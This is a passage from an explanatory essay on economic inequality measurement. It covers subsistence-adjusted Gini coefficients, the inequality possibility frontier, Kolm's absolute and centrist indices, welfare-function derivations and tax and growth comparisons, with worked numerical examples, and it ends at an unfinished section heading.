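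This comes close to what Allègre means by people sharing a more comparable well-being. But it has the same problem as Dalton's index, since the answer depends on the income at which welfare is zero. With √x + 10 as the welfare function, the Gini coefficient of welfare rises from 0.040 to 0.051 when incomes double.

### The case that inequality is worse in a rich society

The same relative gap is worse in a rich society if inequality aversion rises with income. A formula of roughly this kind was once part of the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries by health, education and average income. From 1991 to 1998, the index counted average income in full up to a threshold and discounted it more heavily in each band above, so aversion was zero below the threshold and positive above it. Anand (2018) explains in *Recasting Human Development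 Measures* that income now enters the index as a logarithm because extra income brings diminishing returns to human development. A logarithm has a constant aversion of 1, so a doubling of average income counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one, even though each extra dollar counts for less in the rich country.

The argument for counting income in full up to a threshold starts from basic needs. Poor people spend nearly every dollar on food and shelter, so an extra dollar may be worth almost as much to someone on 15 dollars a day as to someone on 10. Once people have met these needs, they spend extra money on things that matter less, and the value of each additional dollar falls faster. Inequality aversion is then close to zero at low incomes and greater at higher ones, which makes equality a luxury good.

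Allègre also starts from basic needs but reaches the opposite conclusion, because the two arguments make different assumptions about income near the minimum. If an income below the minimum is useless, the first dollars above it are the most valuable and aversion is highest there, as with log(x − 5). If half the minimum does about half as much good as the whole, aversion starts low. Rent fits the first pattern, since half the rent doesn't get half a room, while food may fit the second over some range. The claim that necessities matter most therefore doesn't settle whether the index should rise or fall with growth.

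Aversion may also fall over one range of incomes and rise over another. If the social marginal value of income is e^(−x/40)/(x − 5), for incomes above 5, then aversion is x/(x − 5) + x/40, which is 2.25 at an income of 10, 1.83 at 20 and 2.59 at 60. A society whose relative gap stayed the same would become less unequal as it escaped severe poverty and more unequal as it grew rich. The welfare function satisfies the transfer principle throughout, so accepting that principle is no reason to choose a function whose aversion only rises or only falls with income.

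Some also say that a rich society can afford equality, which is literally true when equal shares in a poor society would be too small to live on. Suppose that two people have 8 dollars between them and each needs 5 to survive. Under (3, 5) one of them survives, and under (4, 4) neither does. Moving a dollar from the richer person to the poorer makes things worse here, so the transfer principle itself fails, along with every welfare function that satisfies it. Such cases occur in famines, but they don't help with A and B, where the poorer person already has more than 5 dollars.

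Above the minimum, how affordable redistribution is depends on its goal. Giving the poorer person another 5 dollars costs the richer person a sixth of her income in A and a twelfth in B. Complete equality costs her a third in both (from 30 to 20, or from 60 to 40). So a rich society has less excuse for failing to provide a fixed amount of help. That is a strong reason for it to relieve poverty, but it doesn't show that its income distribution is more unequal.

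### Income above subsistence

If people must spend a certain amount just to stay alive, only income above that amount can let some live better than others. A simple way to measure inequality on this view is to subtract the subsistence amount s from every income and compute the Gini coefficient of the remainder, which Allègre calls discretionary income.

With s at 5 dollars, discretionary incomes are (5, 25) in A and (15, 55) in B. Their Gini coefficients are 0.333 and 0.286. Subtracting the same amount from everyone leaves the gaps alone and lowers the mean, so in general

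Gini of income above subsistence = absolute Gini / (μ − s) = G · a/(a − 1)

where a is mean income as a multiple of subsistence. The correction multiplies the ordinary Gini coefficient by 1.33 when the mean is 4 times subsistence, as in A, and by 1.14 when it is 8 times, as in B. At 40 times it is only 1.03. A measure based on discretionary income therefore differs most from a relative index in the poorest societies, and is almost the same in rich ones.

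Equal additions also lower this measure, from 0.333 in A to 0.2 in C = (20, 40). Because the measure falls under both kinds of growth, it is not an intermediate index. In Ebert's classification, it is ultra-rightist.

The measure stays constant only if growth favours the rich. Tripling both discretionary incomes in A gives (15, 75), and adding back subsistence gives total incomes of (20, 80). The richer person receives 50 of the 60 new dollars, and her income grows by 167 percent while the poorer person's doubles. The ordinary Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.30, but inequality measured by discretionary income has not changed. This result is easier to accept if the poorer person in A was close to starvation than if the subsistence level of 5 dollars is merely a convenient figure.

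### The inequality possibility frontier

In *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011), the economists Branko Milanovic, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson used subsistence differently. They asked how unequal a society could be if everyone had to receive at least enough to live on. In a very poor society the surplus is small, so even a ruler who took all of it could not make the Gini coefficient large. The inequality possibility frontier shows the highest possible Gini coefficient at each level of mean income.

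To derive the frontier, suppose that one person in a population of n takes the whole surplus and the other n − 1 receive s each. Total income is nμ, so the richest person has nμ − (n − 1)s, which is n(μ − s) more than anyone else. Everyone else has the same income, so the only gaps are between this person and the other n − 1. Counting each gap in both directions, as the formula for the Gini coefficient does, they add up to 2(n − 1) · n(μ − s). Dividing by 2n²μ gives

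highest possible Gini = ((n − 1)/n) · (μ − s)/μ = ((n − 1)/n) · (a − 1)/a

In a large population (n − 1)/n is practically 1, which leaves (a − 1)/a. Allègre repeats an example from the three economists with 100 people and a subsistence income of 10. If total income is 1,050, the single member of the upper class can have at most 60, and the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.047. If total income is 2,000, a dictator who takes the whole surplus above subsistence raises the Gini to 0.495. Mean income has less than doubled, but the surplus has grown from 50 to 1,000.

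The extraction ratio is the actual Gini coefficient divided by the highest possible one. In a large population it equals G · a/(a − 1), which is also the formula for the Gini coefficient of income above subsistence. The two are therefore equal if they use the same subsistence level, although Allègre presents them as alternative indicators. If A and B were large populations, each with half its members at each of its two incomes, their highest possible Gini coefficients would be 0.75 and 0.875, and their extraction ratios would be 0.333 and 0.286.

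Allègre summarises historical estimates that pre-industrial societies had Gini coefficients similar to those of industrial societies today, but much higher inequality as a share of the feasible maximum. He applies the idea of a feasible maximum to France, where Thomas Piketty found that the richest tenth received about half of all income from 1780 to 1910. Allègre suggests that if the country grew richer while this share stayed the same, one could conclude that inequality fell.

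The differences between countries can be just as large. For the early 2000s, the highest possible Gini coefficient was 0.557 in Nigeria and 0.982 in the United States. If both countries had an actual coefficient of 0.40, the extraction ratio would be 72 percent in Nigeria and 41 percent in the United States. Sweden's maximum was 0.973, close to the American figure even though average income was about 45 percent higher in the United States, because both countries were so far above subsistence.

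A low extraction ratio in a rich country is weak evidence that its people live in similar conditions. The frontier is the greatest inequality a ruler could impose when dividing a fixed total income, but a population living at bare subsistence could not produce Sweden's income. A modern economy needs healthy, educated workers, so Sweden's real maximum is lower than 0.973, though the formula does not show by how much. The formula is more realistic for an agrarian empire, whose farmers could produce its income while living close to subsistence.

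The appropriate measure also depends on why one cares about inequality. Allègre recommends discretionary income for comparing living conditions across long periods or between countries at different levels of development. For the concern that very high incomes endanger democracy, he considers the richest 1 percent's share of income more relevant. That share does not change when all incomes grow by the same percentage. If political influence comes from outspending other people, the richer person in B has no more of it than the richer person in A, even if the poorer person in B eats better.

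### How to fix the subsistence level

Milanovic and colleagues' calculation for Sweden and the United States used the same subsistence income for every country and date, 400 dollars a year in purchasing power. Allègre doubts that anyone could live on that in Sweden today. Average income is about 40 times this minimum in Sweden and 58 times in the United States. Raising the minimum to 4,000 dollars reduces these multiples to 4 and 5.8, and the highest possible Gini coefficients to 0.75 and 0.83. If both countries had an actual coefficient of 0.30, their extraction ratios would be nearly equal with the lower minimum, at 31 percent. With the higher minimum, the ratio would be 40 percent in Sweden and 36 percent in the United States, so Sweden would rank as more unequal because it is poorer.

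Even a small change in the subsistence level s can reverse a ranking. Compare A with (20, 70), a richer distribution whose ordinary Gini coefficient is 0.278. If subsistence is 2 dollars, the Gini coefficient of discretionary income is 0.278 in A and 0.291 in (20, 70), so A is less unequal. If subsistence is 5 dollars, the coefficients are 0.333 and 0.313, so A is more unequal. The measure also stops making sense when someone's income is below s. If subsistence is 12 dollars, the poorer person in A has a discretionary income of minus 2 dollars and the coefficient is 0.625, which is above the maximum of 0.5 for two people with no negative incomes.

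It is hard to agree on a minimum even within one country. Sen recounts that in India a study group set the poverty line in 1962 at 20 rupees a month, at 1960–61 prices, without specifying a nutritional norm or a set of prices to justify the figure. Later researchers used 15 rupees for rural areas and 18 or 22.50 for towns. Sen thought many such estimates took account of prevailing social ideas about poverty, and the same researchers would presumably have chosen different norms for the United States.

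If the minimum rises with average income, the case for a falling index is weaker. Suppose the minimum is always a quarter of mean income, which is 5 dollars in A and 10 in B. The discretionary incomes are then (5, 25) and (10, 50), and both have a Gini coefficient of 0.333. A measure of inequality above a minimum that grows in proportion to the mean is therefore scale invariant. If the minimum rises only to 7.5 dollars in B, the coefficient falls to 0.308, compared with 0.286 if the minimum stays at 5 dollars. If it rises to 12 dollars, the coefficient increases to 0.357.

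In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) considers whether a poverty line should be absolute or relative. He argues that what people need to be able to do may be the same everywhere, but the income they need to do it depends on how others live. Taking part in community life without shame requires better clothes and more possessions in a rich country than in a poor one, although people don't need more calories. The necessary minimum income probably rises with average income, but less than proportionally, at least when a society is growing out of severe poverty. Proportional growth would then still reduce a measure of inequality in income above that minimum, but by less than if the minimum were fixed at 400 dollars.

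## 1976: Kolm's case for judging inequality by absolute differences

Serge-Christophe Kolm began his case against scale invariance, in the two-part article *Unequal Inequalities* (1976), with the French strikes of May 1968. A student revolt had set off a general strike, and on his account the Grenelle agreements ended it by raising all pay by 13 percent. A labourer on 80 pounds a month got about 10 pounds more, and an executive on 800 pounds got about 100 more. The radicals felt cheated because they thought the settlement had made incomes much more unequal, although raising all incomes by the same percentage leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged.

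The executive earned ten times as much as the labourer before and after the pay rise, but the gap between them grew from 720 to 810 pounds. The Nation describes the strike as a mass revolt against low pay, poor working conditions and workplace hierarchy, which helps to explain the anger. An equal percentage rise preserves the pay hierarchy and gives the most money to the highest paid.

The actual settlement was less uniform than Kolm's example. Private employers were to raise wages by 7 percent in June, counting any rises since January, and by 10 percent from October. But the minimum wage rose by 35 percent, according to the French reinsurance company SCOR (2018). If Kolm's labourer was on the minimum wage and the executive got 10 percent, their pay would be 108 and 880 pounds. The ratio falls from 10 to 8.1, so every standard index falls, but the gap grows from 720 to 772 pounds before any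 correction for rising prices. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Inequality in France* (2023) reports that net wage inequality fell significantly from 1968 to 1985. The gap in purchasing power could still have grown over that period if real pay rose fast enough.

### Rightist, leftist and centrist

Kolm's labels "rightist" and "leftist" reflect how much of any new income the poorer person must get to keep measured inequality from rising. If total income in A = (10, 30) grows by 20 dollars, a relative index stays the same when the poorer person gets 5 dollars, and an absolute index stays the same only when she gets 10. Joshua Greenstein, an economist writing on the blog Developing Economics, explains "leftist" in roughly this way, saying that absolute measures usually require a larger share of growth to go to the bottom before they show a fall in inequality. In 1997 Ebert called the rightist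 and leftist concepts well known.

The labels fit a dispute over pay rises but not one over taxes. Suppose a government wants 10 dollars from the two people in A. A poll tax of 5 dollars each leaves (5, 25), and an absolute index doesn't change. An income tax of 25 percent leaves (7.5, 22.5), and the absolute Gini falls from 5 to 3.75. On the leftist index, therefore, a poll tax is neutral and a flat-rate income tax reduces inequality. On the relative Gini coefficient, the income tax is neutral and the poll tax raises inequality from 0.25 to 0.333, which is much closer to the left's view of poll taxes.

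A left-wing reader of Greenstein's article had a different doubt. In this reader's experience, the left cares about people's relative position in society, while conservatives care only about absolute deprivation, if at all. But an absolute index measures the dollar gaps between people's incomes, not absolute deprivation, so it is zero if everyone is equally destitute.

Kolm leaned more to the left than to the right, in Subramanian's view, but saw logical and moral problems in both extremes. Someone can share the radicals' anger about Grenelle without accepting translation invariance, which is a much stronger claim than that equal percentage rises increase inequality.

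### The argument from purchasing power

Two premises support the radicals' complaint: inequality concerns what separates people, and income separates people by purchasing power, since a dollar buys the same goods whoever spends it. When all incomes grow by the same percentage, the richer person's advantage in purchasing power grows too, so inequality increases. A change of currency doesn't affect this reasoning. In *The evolution of global inequality*, Bosmans, Decancq and Decoster (2011) cite Kolm among those who rejected the view that scale invariance is a harmless rule about units.

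The premise that inequality concerns what separates people is hard to deny, but it doesn't favour differences over ratios. The richer person in A can buy 20 dollars' worth more than the poorer one and three times as much, and both facts describe how far apart they are. In 1999 Kolm returned to the choice, asking whether someone who finds (2, 4) as unequal as (1, 2) because the ratios are the same would also find (0.1, 10) as unequal as (0.01, 1). If these are dollars a day, both people in (0.01, 1) are destitute, but only one is in (0.1, 10). The second comparison makes scale invariance look doubtful at very low incomes. It is weaker support for an absolute index, because the two distributions differ partly in that one person has escaped destitution.

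The premise about purchasing power is true of bread, which farmers can produce more of as incomes grow, but not of things in fixed supply. If the two people in A each spend a quarter of their income on land, and there are ten plots, the poorer one gets 2.5 plots and the richer one 7.5. After both incomes double, they each get the same number of plots at twice the price. The richer person's advantage in land depends on the ratio of their incomes, so equal percentage growth doesn't widen it. The argument is therefore stronger where growth brings more goods than where people compete for the same houses or political influence.

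Even for bread, the conclusion holds only if an extra dollar of difference matters as much in a rich society as in a poor one. One objection is that a fixed gap matters less as everyone grows richer. In A, a gap of twenty dollars a day separates hunger from having enough, but hardly anyone would notice the same gap between incomes of 1,010 and 1,030. Like Subramanian's comparison of (0, 1) with (99, 100), this is a good reason to reject translation invariance.

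The example of 1,010 and 1,030 is not yet a reason to accept scale invariance, which requires the importance of a dollar's difference to fall in exact inverse proportion to mean income, so that it halves whenever the mean doubles. Suppose instead that it falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the mean. Dividing the gap by that square root gives 4.5 in A = (10, 30), 6.3 in B = (20, 60) and 3.7 in C = (20, 40). Inequality then rises when both incomes double, as the radicals thought, and falls when both people get the same increase. One can therefore accept the point about 1,010 and 1,030 and still agree with the radicals about Grenelle.

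### The absolute index

Kolm's absolute index is based on the pure leftist view and measures the income per person lost to inequality, K = μ − y_e, where μ is mean income and y_e is the equally distributed equivalent income. Bossert and colleagues trace the welfare approach to absolute indices back to Kolm's work of 1969. Deriving the index's formula requires a welfare function that is both additive, W = Σ f(xᵢ), and translatable.

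The derivation resembles the one for Atkinson's index. If W is translatable, adding t to both of two people's incomes, x and y, must not affect the rate at which society would trade income between them:

f′(x) / f′(y) = f′(x + t) / f′(y + t)

Cross-multiplying, differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives f′(x) · f″(y) = f′(y) · f″(x), or

f″(x) / f′(x) = f″(y) / f′(y)

Since x and y can vary independently, both sides must equal a constant. Call it −k. The social marginal value of income then falls at the constant rate k, so f′(x) = a · e^(−kx), and integrating gives

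f(x) = b − (a/k) · e^(−kx)

The constant a is positive because more income is better, and the transfer principle requires k to be positive. Setting f(y_e) equal to the average of f(xᵢ) removes both a and b:

y_e = −(1/k) · ln[ (1/n) Σᵢ e^(−kxᵢ) ]

Subtracting this from the mean, and moving μ inside the logarithm, gives Kolm's index:

K = (1/k) · ln[ (1/n) Σᵢ e^(k(μ − xᵢ)) ]

K depends only on distances from the mean, so adding the same amount to every income does not change it. In A the distances are 10 and −10. With k = 0.1, the exponentials are e and 1/e, their average is 1.543, and K is ten times the logarithm of that average, or 4.34. C has the same distances, so its K is also 4.34. In B the distances are 20 and −20, the average is 3.762, and K is 13.25. Society could give up 4.34 dollars per person in A, or 13.25 in B, and be no worse off if it shared the rest equally.

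| k, per dollar | K in A and C | K in B | Cents that must arrive in A and C | Cents that must arrive in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 82 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 4.34 | 13.25 | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.31 | 19.31 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last two columns apply Atkinson's leaky bucket, showing how much of a dollar from the richer person must reach the poorer one for the transfer to be worth making. This amount is e^(−k · gap), so it is the same in A and C, whereas under Atkinson's index it was the same in A and B. As k grows, K approaches the distance between the mean and the lowest income, which is 10 in A and 20 in B.

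Doubling incomes doubles the absolute Gini but roughly triples K when k is 0.1. When income gaps are small, K is approximately k/2 times the variance, which quadruples when incomes double. B is therefore more unequal than A on any absolute index, but how much more depends on the index.

K is also consistent with the view that a fixed gap does less harm among richer people, if we measure harm in welfare. With f(x) = −e^(−0.1x), the welfare per person lost to inequality is 0.073 in A and 0.027 in C. But an extra dollar also adds less welfare in C, by the same factor, so making up for the loss still takes 4.34 dollars. Anyone who objects to Kolm that a fixed gap matters less among richer people must therefore mean that they would give up less income to close it.

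### Aversion that grows without limit

Since f″(x)/f′(x) is −k, the relative inequality aversion of this welfare function is kx. With k = 0.1, it is 1 at an income of 10 dollars a day, 3 at 30 dollars and 6 at 60 dollars. At 200 dollars a day, an ordinary income in a rich country, it is 20. A judge using this function would take a dollar from someone with 200 dollars a day even if only a two-hundredth of a cent reached someone with 100 dollars.

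A smaller k avoids this result but makes the judge nearly indifferent to inequality among the poor. With k = 0.01, aversion is a more reasonable 2 at an income of 200, but taking a dollar from someone on 3 dollars a day to help someone on 1 dollar a day counts as an improvement only if at least 98 cents reach the poorer person. A value of k that suits one society may therefore be absurd in another, which is awkward for an index meant to compare societies.

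*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) also illustrates the difficulty. It examines how much of Ana's income is protected from being sacrificed for a gain to Ben, and shows that the answer corresponds to the invariance of the welfare function. Suppose that both have 20 dollars. With k = 0.1, no gain to Ben, however large, can justify taking more than 6.93 dollars from Ana. If both have 2,000 dollars, the limit is still 6.93 dollars, although Ana would hardly miss them. With Atkinson's function and an aversion of 2, the limit is half of Ana's income, or 10 dollars in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

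These examples count against the exponential welfare function and only indirectly against absolute measures, since the absolute Gini doesn't use that function. But additivity and translation invariance together require the exponential function, so anyone who finds the results unacceptable has to give up one of those two properties.

### Kolm's centrist index

Kolm's centrist index gives up translation invariance. It starts from the condition that

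s · I(x) = I(s(x + m) − m), for every s > 0

where m is a positive constant. As D'Ambrosio (2022), in *Inequality Analysis Tools*, explains, m expresses a value judgement about what kind of inequality matters. The condition says that if we add m to every income, multiply the results by s and then subtract m again, inequality must also be multiplied by s. For an additive welfare function, the loss of income per person that satisfies it is

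I = μ + m − [ (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ + m)^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε))

This is the dollar loss that Atkinson's welfare function would give if everyone had m dollars more. With ε = 2, the expression in square brackets, raised to its power, is a harmonic mean. Adding m = 10 to each income in A gives 20 and 40. Their harmonic mean is 26.67, which is 3.33 below their average.

| Constant m, in dollars | A = (10, 30) | B = (20, 60) | C = (20, 40) |
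|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 8.00 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 2.86 | 0.77 |

In every row the index rises from A to B and falls from A to C, as an intermediate index should. A larger constant m makes the index less responsive to equal additions. From A to C it falls by a third when m is 0, a quarter when m is 10 and 8 percent when m is 100. The values also shrink as m grows, because adding 100 dollars to everyone's income makes any gap count for less when ε is fixed. If ε grows with m so that ε/m stays equal to k, the index approaches K.

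Relative inequality aversion is now ε · x/(x + m), which rises with income but never exceeds ε. If Ana and Ben both have 2,000 dollars, ε is 2 and m is 10, the most society could take from Ana is 1,005 dollars, which is much easier to defend than 6.93 dollars. With ε = 1 and m = 10, the function is log(x + 10), under which equality was a luxury good.

This flexibility requires a second parameter. Kolm's condition also specifies which change multiplies inequality by s, but not which change leaves it the same. Later economists built intermediate measures around a mix of proportional and equal additions that leaves inequality unchanged. Bosmans and colleagues describe one such measure, based on Kolm's, in which a larger constant shifts the mix towards equal additions.

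### Transfers among the poor and among the rich

Kolm also proposed a principle of diminishing transfers, which strengthens the transfer principle. If two people are a fixed number of dollars apart, moving a given amount from the richer to the poorer should reduce inequality more when both are poor than when both are rich.

Suppose four people have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dollars. Moving 5 dollars from the person with 20 to the person with 10 lowers the variance from 125 to 112.5, and so does moving 5 dollars from the person with 40 to the person with 30. With k = 0.1, the first transfer lowers K from 5.54 to 4.49, while the second lowers it only to 5.40. K therefore satisfies the principle, but the variance, which is also an absolute measure, does not.

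This answers an objection from the left-wing reader at Developing Economics, who imagined households with yearly incomes of 1,000, 1 million and 3 million dollars. The largest gap is between the two richest, so an absolute measure seemed to treat it as the most urgent. The variance does behave this way, since moving 1,000 dollars from the richest household to the middle one lowers it about twice as much as moving 1,000 dollars from the middle household to the poorest. But with k at one per million dollars, the transfer to the poorest household lowers K about twice as much as the transfer to the middle one.

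The principle of diminishing transfers is nevertheless in some tension with an absolute index. Under the principle, a 10-dollar gap at the bottom of a society deserves more attention than the same gap at the top, while under translation invariance the gap deserves as much attention after everyone has become 100 dollars richer as it did before. The two are compatible if what matters is a person's place among her contemporaries. They are harder to reconcile if the poor deserve more attention because they lack food, since the gap at the bottom should then matter less once everyone has enough. Kolm's centrist index allows for this, because its measure of the income per person lost to a fixed gap falls when everyone's income rises by the same amount.

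By 1999 Kolm was asking whether a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality at all. It narrows the gap between those two, but it can separate the receiver from people who were equally poor and the giver from people who were equally rich. If four people have (10, 10, 30, 30), moving 5 dollars from one rich person to one poor person gives (10, 15, 25, 30), which makes both pairs of equals unequal. The absolute Gini still falls, from 5 to 4.38, because the other gaps shrink by more in total, but an observer who cares most about equality among people in the same position could reasonably disagree that inequality has fallen.

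Kolm added that the transfer may be good whatever it does to inequality, because it relieves someone's poverty or because it is just. K does not measure inequality separately from these reasons, because it is derived from a welfare function. Any transfer that raises welfare without changing total income also lowers K, even if its only merit is that a poor person needed the money.

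## 1978 to 1980: what each kind of invariance requires of social welfare

Atkinson and Kolm each started with a welfare function and derived an index of inequality from it. Someone who publishes a Gini coefficient has usually not chosen a welfare function at all, but the coefficient can still imply one. Blackorby and Donaldson (1978), in *Measures of relative equality and their meaning in terms of social welfare*, showed how to recover it. The method rearranges Atkinson's definition of his index:

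y_e = μ(1 − I)

Here μ is mean income, y_e is the equally distributed equivalent income, and I can be any relative index that never exceeds 1. If I is the Gini coefficient, y_e is 15 in A = (10, 30), 30 in B = (20, 60) and 25 in C = (20, 40). Because the index is scale invariant, a welfare function recovered this way is always homothetic, as with Atkinson's index.

The method doesn't work for every index. Suppose three people have 10 dollars each and a fourth has 50. The coefficient of variation is 0.87, which makes y_e 2.7 dollars, less than anyone has. If the fourth person's income rises to 90 dollars, the coefficient rises to 1.15 and y_e falls to −4.6 dollars, although nobody has lost anything. An index can therefore satisfy the transfer principle and still imply a welfare function that hardly anyone would accept.

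### Absolute indices and translatable functions

In 1980 Blackorby and Donaldson did the same for absolute indices, in *A Theoretical Treatment of Indices of Absolute Inequality* (1980). The index is now an amount of money, L, so it has to be subtracted from the mean:

y_e = μ − L

If L is the absolute Gini, y_e is the same as with the Gini coefficient, because the absolute Gini is the Gini coefficient times the mean.

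L is translation invariant exactly when the welfare function W is translatable. The proof follows the one for Atkinson's index, with addition in place of multiplication. If W is translatable, adding δ to every income raises both y_e and the mean by δ, so L stays the same. Conversely, if L is translation invariant, adding δ to every income raises y_e by δ for every distribution. The ranking of any two distributions by y_e therefore stays the same, so W is translatable.

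With a translatable function, L is also the amount each person would need to receive to make up for inequality. Adding 5 dollars to each income in A gives (15, 35), which the function behind the Gini coefficient ranks as equal to 20 dollars for everyone. That function is also homothetic, so raising both incomes by one third, to (13.3, 40), has the same effect. This costs 6.67 dollars per person instead of 5, because most of the money goes to the richer person.

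Blackorby and Donaldson (1980), in *Ethical Indices for the Measurement of Poverty*, proved that for poverty too, each homothetic welfare function yields one relative index and each translatable function yields one absolute index. Sen's poverty index is relative and corresponds to the Gini coefficient's welfare function.

*Income Anonymity* (2023) recounts a 1980 result by the economist Kevin Roberts about ranking income distributions in the same order whatever the prices. Unless one person's preferences dictate society's, such a ranking requires both individual and social preferences to be homothetic. If individual preferences were homothetic, rich and poor people would spend the same share of their budgets on food, but they don't. *Income Anonymity* concludes that welfare judgements should be allowed to depend on prices, so that inequality might be more tolerable where necessities are cheap.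 Roberts's result is therefore a weak argument for homothetic welfare functions, because it assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on prices, and there is good reason to drop that assumption.

### Why an additive function cannot be both

Atkinson's welfare function is additive and homothetic, and Kolm's is additive and translatable. An additive function W = Σ f(xᵢ) that was both would have to satisfy the conditions from which the two men's formulas follow:

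−x · f″(x) / f′(x) = ε and −f″(x) / f′(x) = k, at every income x

Together these require ε = kx. Since ε and k are constants and x varies, both must be zero. Then f″ is zero, f is a straight line, and W adds up incomes. The equivalent income equals the mean, so inequality does not reduce W.

The same result can be reached in steps, starting from A. Under an additive function, the rate at which society would trade income between two people depends only on their two incomes. If the function is translatable, the rate is the same at (10, 30) as at (20, 40). If it is also homothetic, the rate is the same at (20, 40) as at (10, 20). Repeatedly adding 10 to both incomes and then halving them leads to (10, 15), (10, 12.5), and so on, which halves the gap each time without changing the rate. When two people have practically equal incomes, a dollar is worth practically the same to both, so the rate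 must be one for one at every step, including at A. A judge with a leaky bucket would therefore refuse to carry a dollar from the richer person in A to the poorer if even a cent leaked out.

An additive function that is averse to inequality therefore cannot have both properties. Ebert confirms that requiring scale invariance leaves only Atkinson's functions, while requiring translation invariance leaves only Kolm's. Economists call Kolm's functions Kolm–Pollak functions because Robert Pollak had studied them in 1971.

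### The Gini welfare function

The welfare function behind the Gini coefficient has both properties because it is not additive. With incomes listed from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ, it is

y_e = (1/n²) · Σᵢ (2(n − i) + 1) · xᵢ

For two people, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Doubling all incomes or adding a dollar to each leaves everyone's rank unchanged, so the weights stay the same. Doubling all incomes therefore doubles the weighted sum, and adding a dollar to each raises it by a dollar because the weights sum to 1. Ebert proves that every function linear in ranked incomes has both properties.

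According to Amiel and Cowell's *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity* (1997), Eytan Sheshinski had already used the product of mean income and 1 − G in 1972. Sen interpreted it in 1976, in an article on comparing real national incomes. As Ruiz-Castillo explains, Sen's approach treats bread for one person and bread for another as different goods, each with its own weight. Sen set the weights by rank, so that the poorest person's consumption counts most and the richest person's least. With evenly spaced weights, the total is the Gini welfare function. Setting the weights requires only the order of people's incomes, not a measure of how much satisfaction anyone gets from a dollar.

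The drawback is that a person's weight depends on what other people earn. Suppose three people have 10, 20 and 30 dollars. Their weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, so taking a dollar from the person with 30 to help the person with 10 is worthwhile if at least 20 cents arrive. If the person with 20 dollars had 40 instead, the person with 30 would no longer be the richest. At least 60 cents would then have to arrive, even though the giver and the receiver have the same incomes as before.

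In a large population, a dollar for someone a tenth of the way up the distribution counts nine times as much as a dollar for someone nine tenths of the way up. The ratio is the same whether their incomes differ by a factor of two or fifty, and whether the country is rich or poor. The function also violates Kolm's principle of diminishing transfers. If four people have 10, 20, 30 and 40 dollars, moving 5 dollars from the second to the first raises y_e by 0.625, and so does moving 5 dollars from the fourth to the third.

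Rank weights also make it harder to calculate national welfare from regional figures. Ebert considers replacing each person's income with the equivalent income of her group, which leaves total welfare unchanged under an additive function. Under a function that is linear in ranked incomes, this replacement can change total welfare unless all the weights are equal, in which case the function violates the transfer principle.

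Additive functions avoid these problems but have another, which Bengt Hansson and Sen pointed out in 1977 and 1978. Magdalou (2018), in *Income inequality measurement*, calls it the Hansson–Sen paradox. If the welfare a person gets from income x is √x, the two people in A have welfare of 3.16 and 5.48, and the Gini coefficient of welfare is 0.134. If welfare is instead the fourth root of x, they have 1.78 and 2.34, and the coefficient is 0.068. Welfare is more equal in the second case, yet Atkinson's index rises from 0.067 to 0.101. The paradox is serious for someone who takes f to measure each person's welfare and wants the index to measure how unequally welfare is distributed. It matters much less if f expresses a judge's aversion to unequal incomes, because a more averse judge should report a larger loss.

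### Taxes that raise the same revenue

Suppose a government needs 4 dollars from the two people in A. The table compares three ways of collecting it.

| Tax | Incomes after tax | Gini coefficient | Absolute Gini | y_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 30) | 0.25 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 percent of income | (9, 27) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 dollars each | (8, 28) | 0.278 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 dollars from the richer person | (10, 26) | 0.222 | 4 | 14 |

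Users of the two Ginis disagree about which tax is neutral, as they did with the earlier income tax and poll tax. But they rank the three taxes in the same order, because each leaves a mean income of 18 dollars. They also agree that the 10 percent tax lowers welfare, measured by y_e, by 1.50 dollars. One user attributes this to a 10 percent fall in mean income with no change in inequality, and the other to a 2-dollar fall in the mean, partly offset by a 50-cent fall in inequality.

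The choice of invariance therefore matters little for deciding how to raise a given sum, but it can affect whether a tax is judged progressive or regressive when someone compares incomes before and after tax, or compares taxes that raise different sums. Even then, part of the disagreement disappears once we count spending. If the government returns the proceeds of the 10 percent tax as 2 dollars for each person, incomes become (11, 29), and both measures fall.

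### Growth that raises both welfare and inequality

Absolute indices rise whenever all incomes grow in proportion, but people who use them can still favor growth, because welfare also depends on the mean. For translatable welfare functions, Ruiz-Castillo writes the change in welfare as the change in mean income minus the change in absolute inequality. From A to B the mean rises by 20 dollars and the absolute Gini by 5, so y_e rises by 15, and someone can consistently say that B is more unequal than A and much better.

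This holds for any growth in which nobody loses, as long as W rises with each person's income. y_e then rises, so L cannot rise by as much as the mean. Even if only the richer person in A gains, and incomes become (10, 50), the mean rises by 10 dollars and the absolute Gini by 5.

A badly chosen welfare formula can fall when someone's income rises, even if it uses a relative index. Amiel and Cowell consider three people with incomes of 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500. If the richest gains 100, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.056 to 0.061. The product μ(1 − G) still rises, from 3,778 to 3,789. But the economists John Chipman and Camilo Dagum had proposed dividing this product by 1 + G, and the result falls from 3,579 to 3,572. Amiel and Cowell derive a condition that rules out such cases. In a large population, it requires a 1 percent rise in mean income to offset a fall of at least 1 percent in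 1 − G. Chipman and Dagum's formula fails this condition because it gives too much weight to inequality.

If somebody loses, whether growth was worthwhile can depend on the choice of welfare function. Suppose that the incomes in A become (8, 50). Welfare increases under the Gini welfare function, with y_e rising from 15 to 18.5. Under the Kolm–Pollak function with k = 0.1 per dollar, y_e falls from 15.7 to 14.8, because the poorer person's loss of 2 dollars outweighs the richer person's gain of 20.

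Proportional growth also raises welfare less under the Kolm–Pollak function than under a homothetic one. Doubling all incomes doubles y_e under any homothetic function, including the Gini welfare function, but under the Kolm–Pollak function with k = 0.1 it raises y_e for A from 15.7 to 26.7, or by 71 percent. An economist who uses the Kolm–Pollak function will therefore report slower welfare growth from the same data, even if every income has grown at the same rate.

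### Pollution, health risk and access to services

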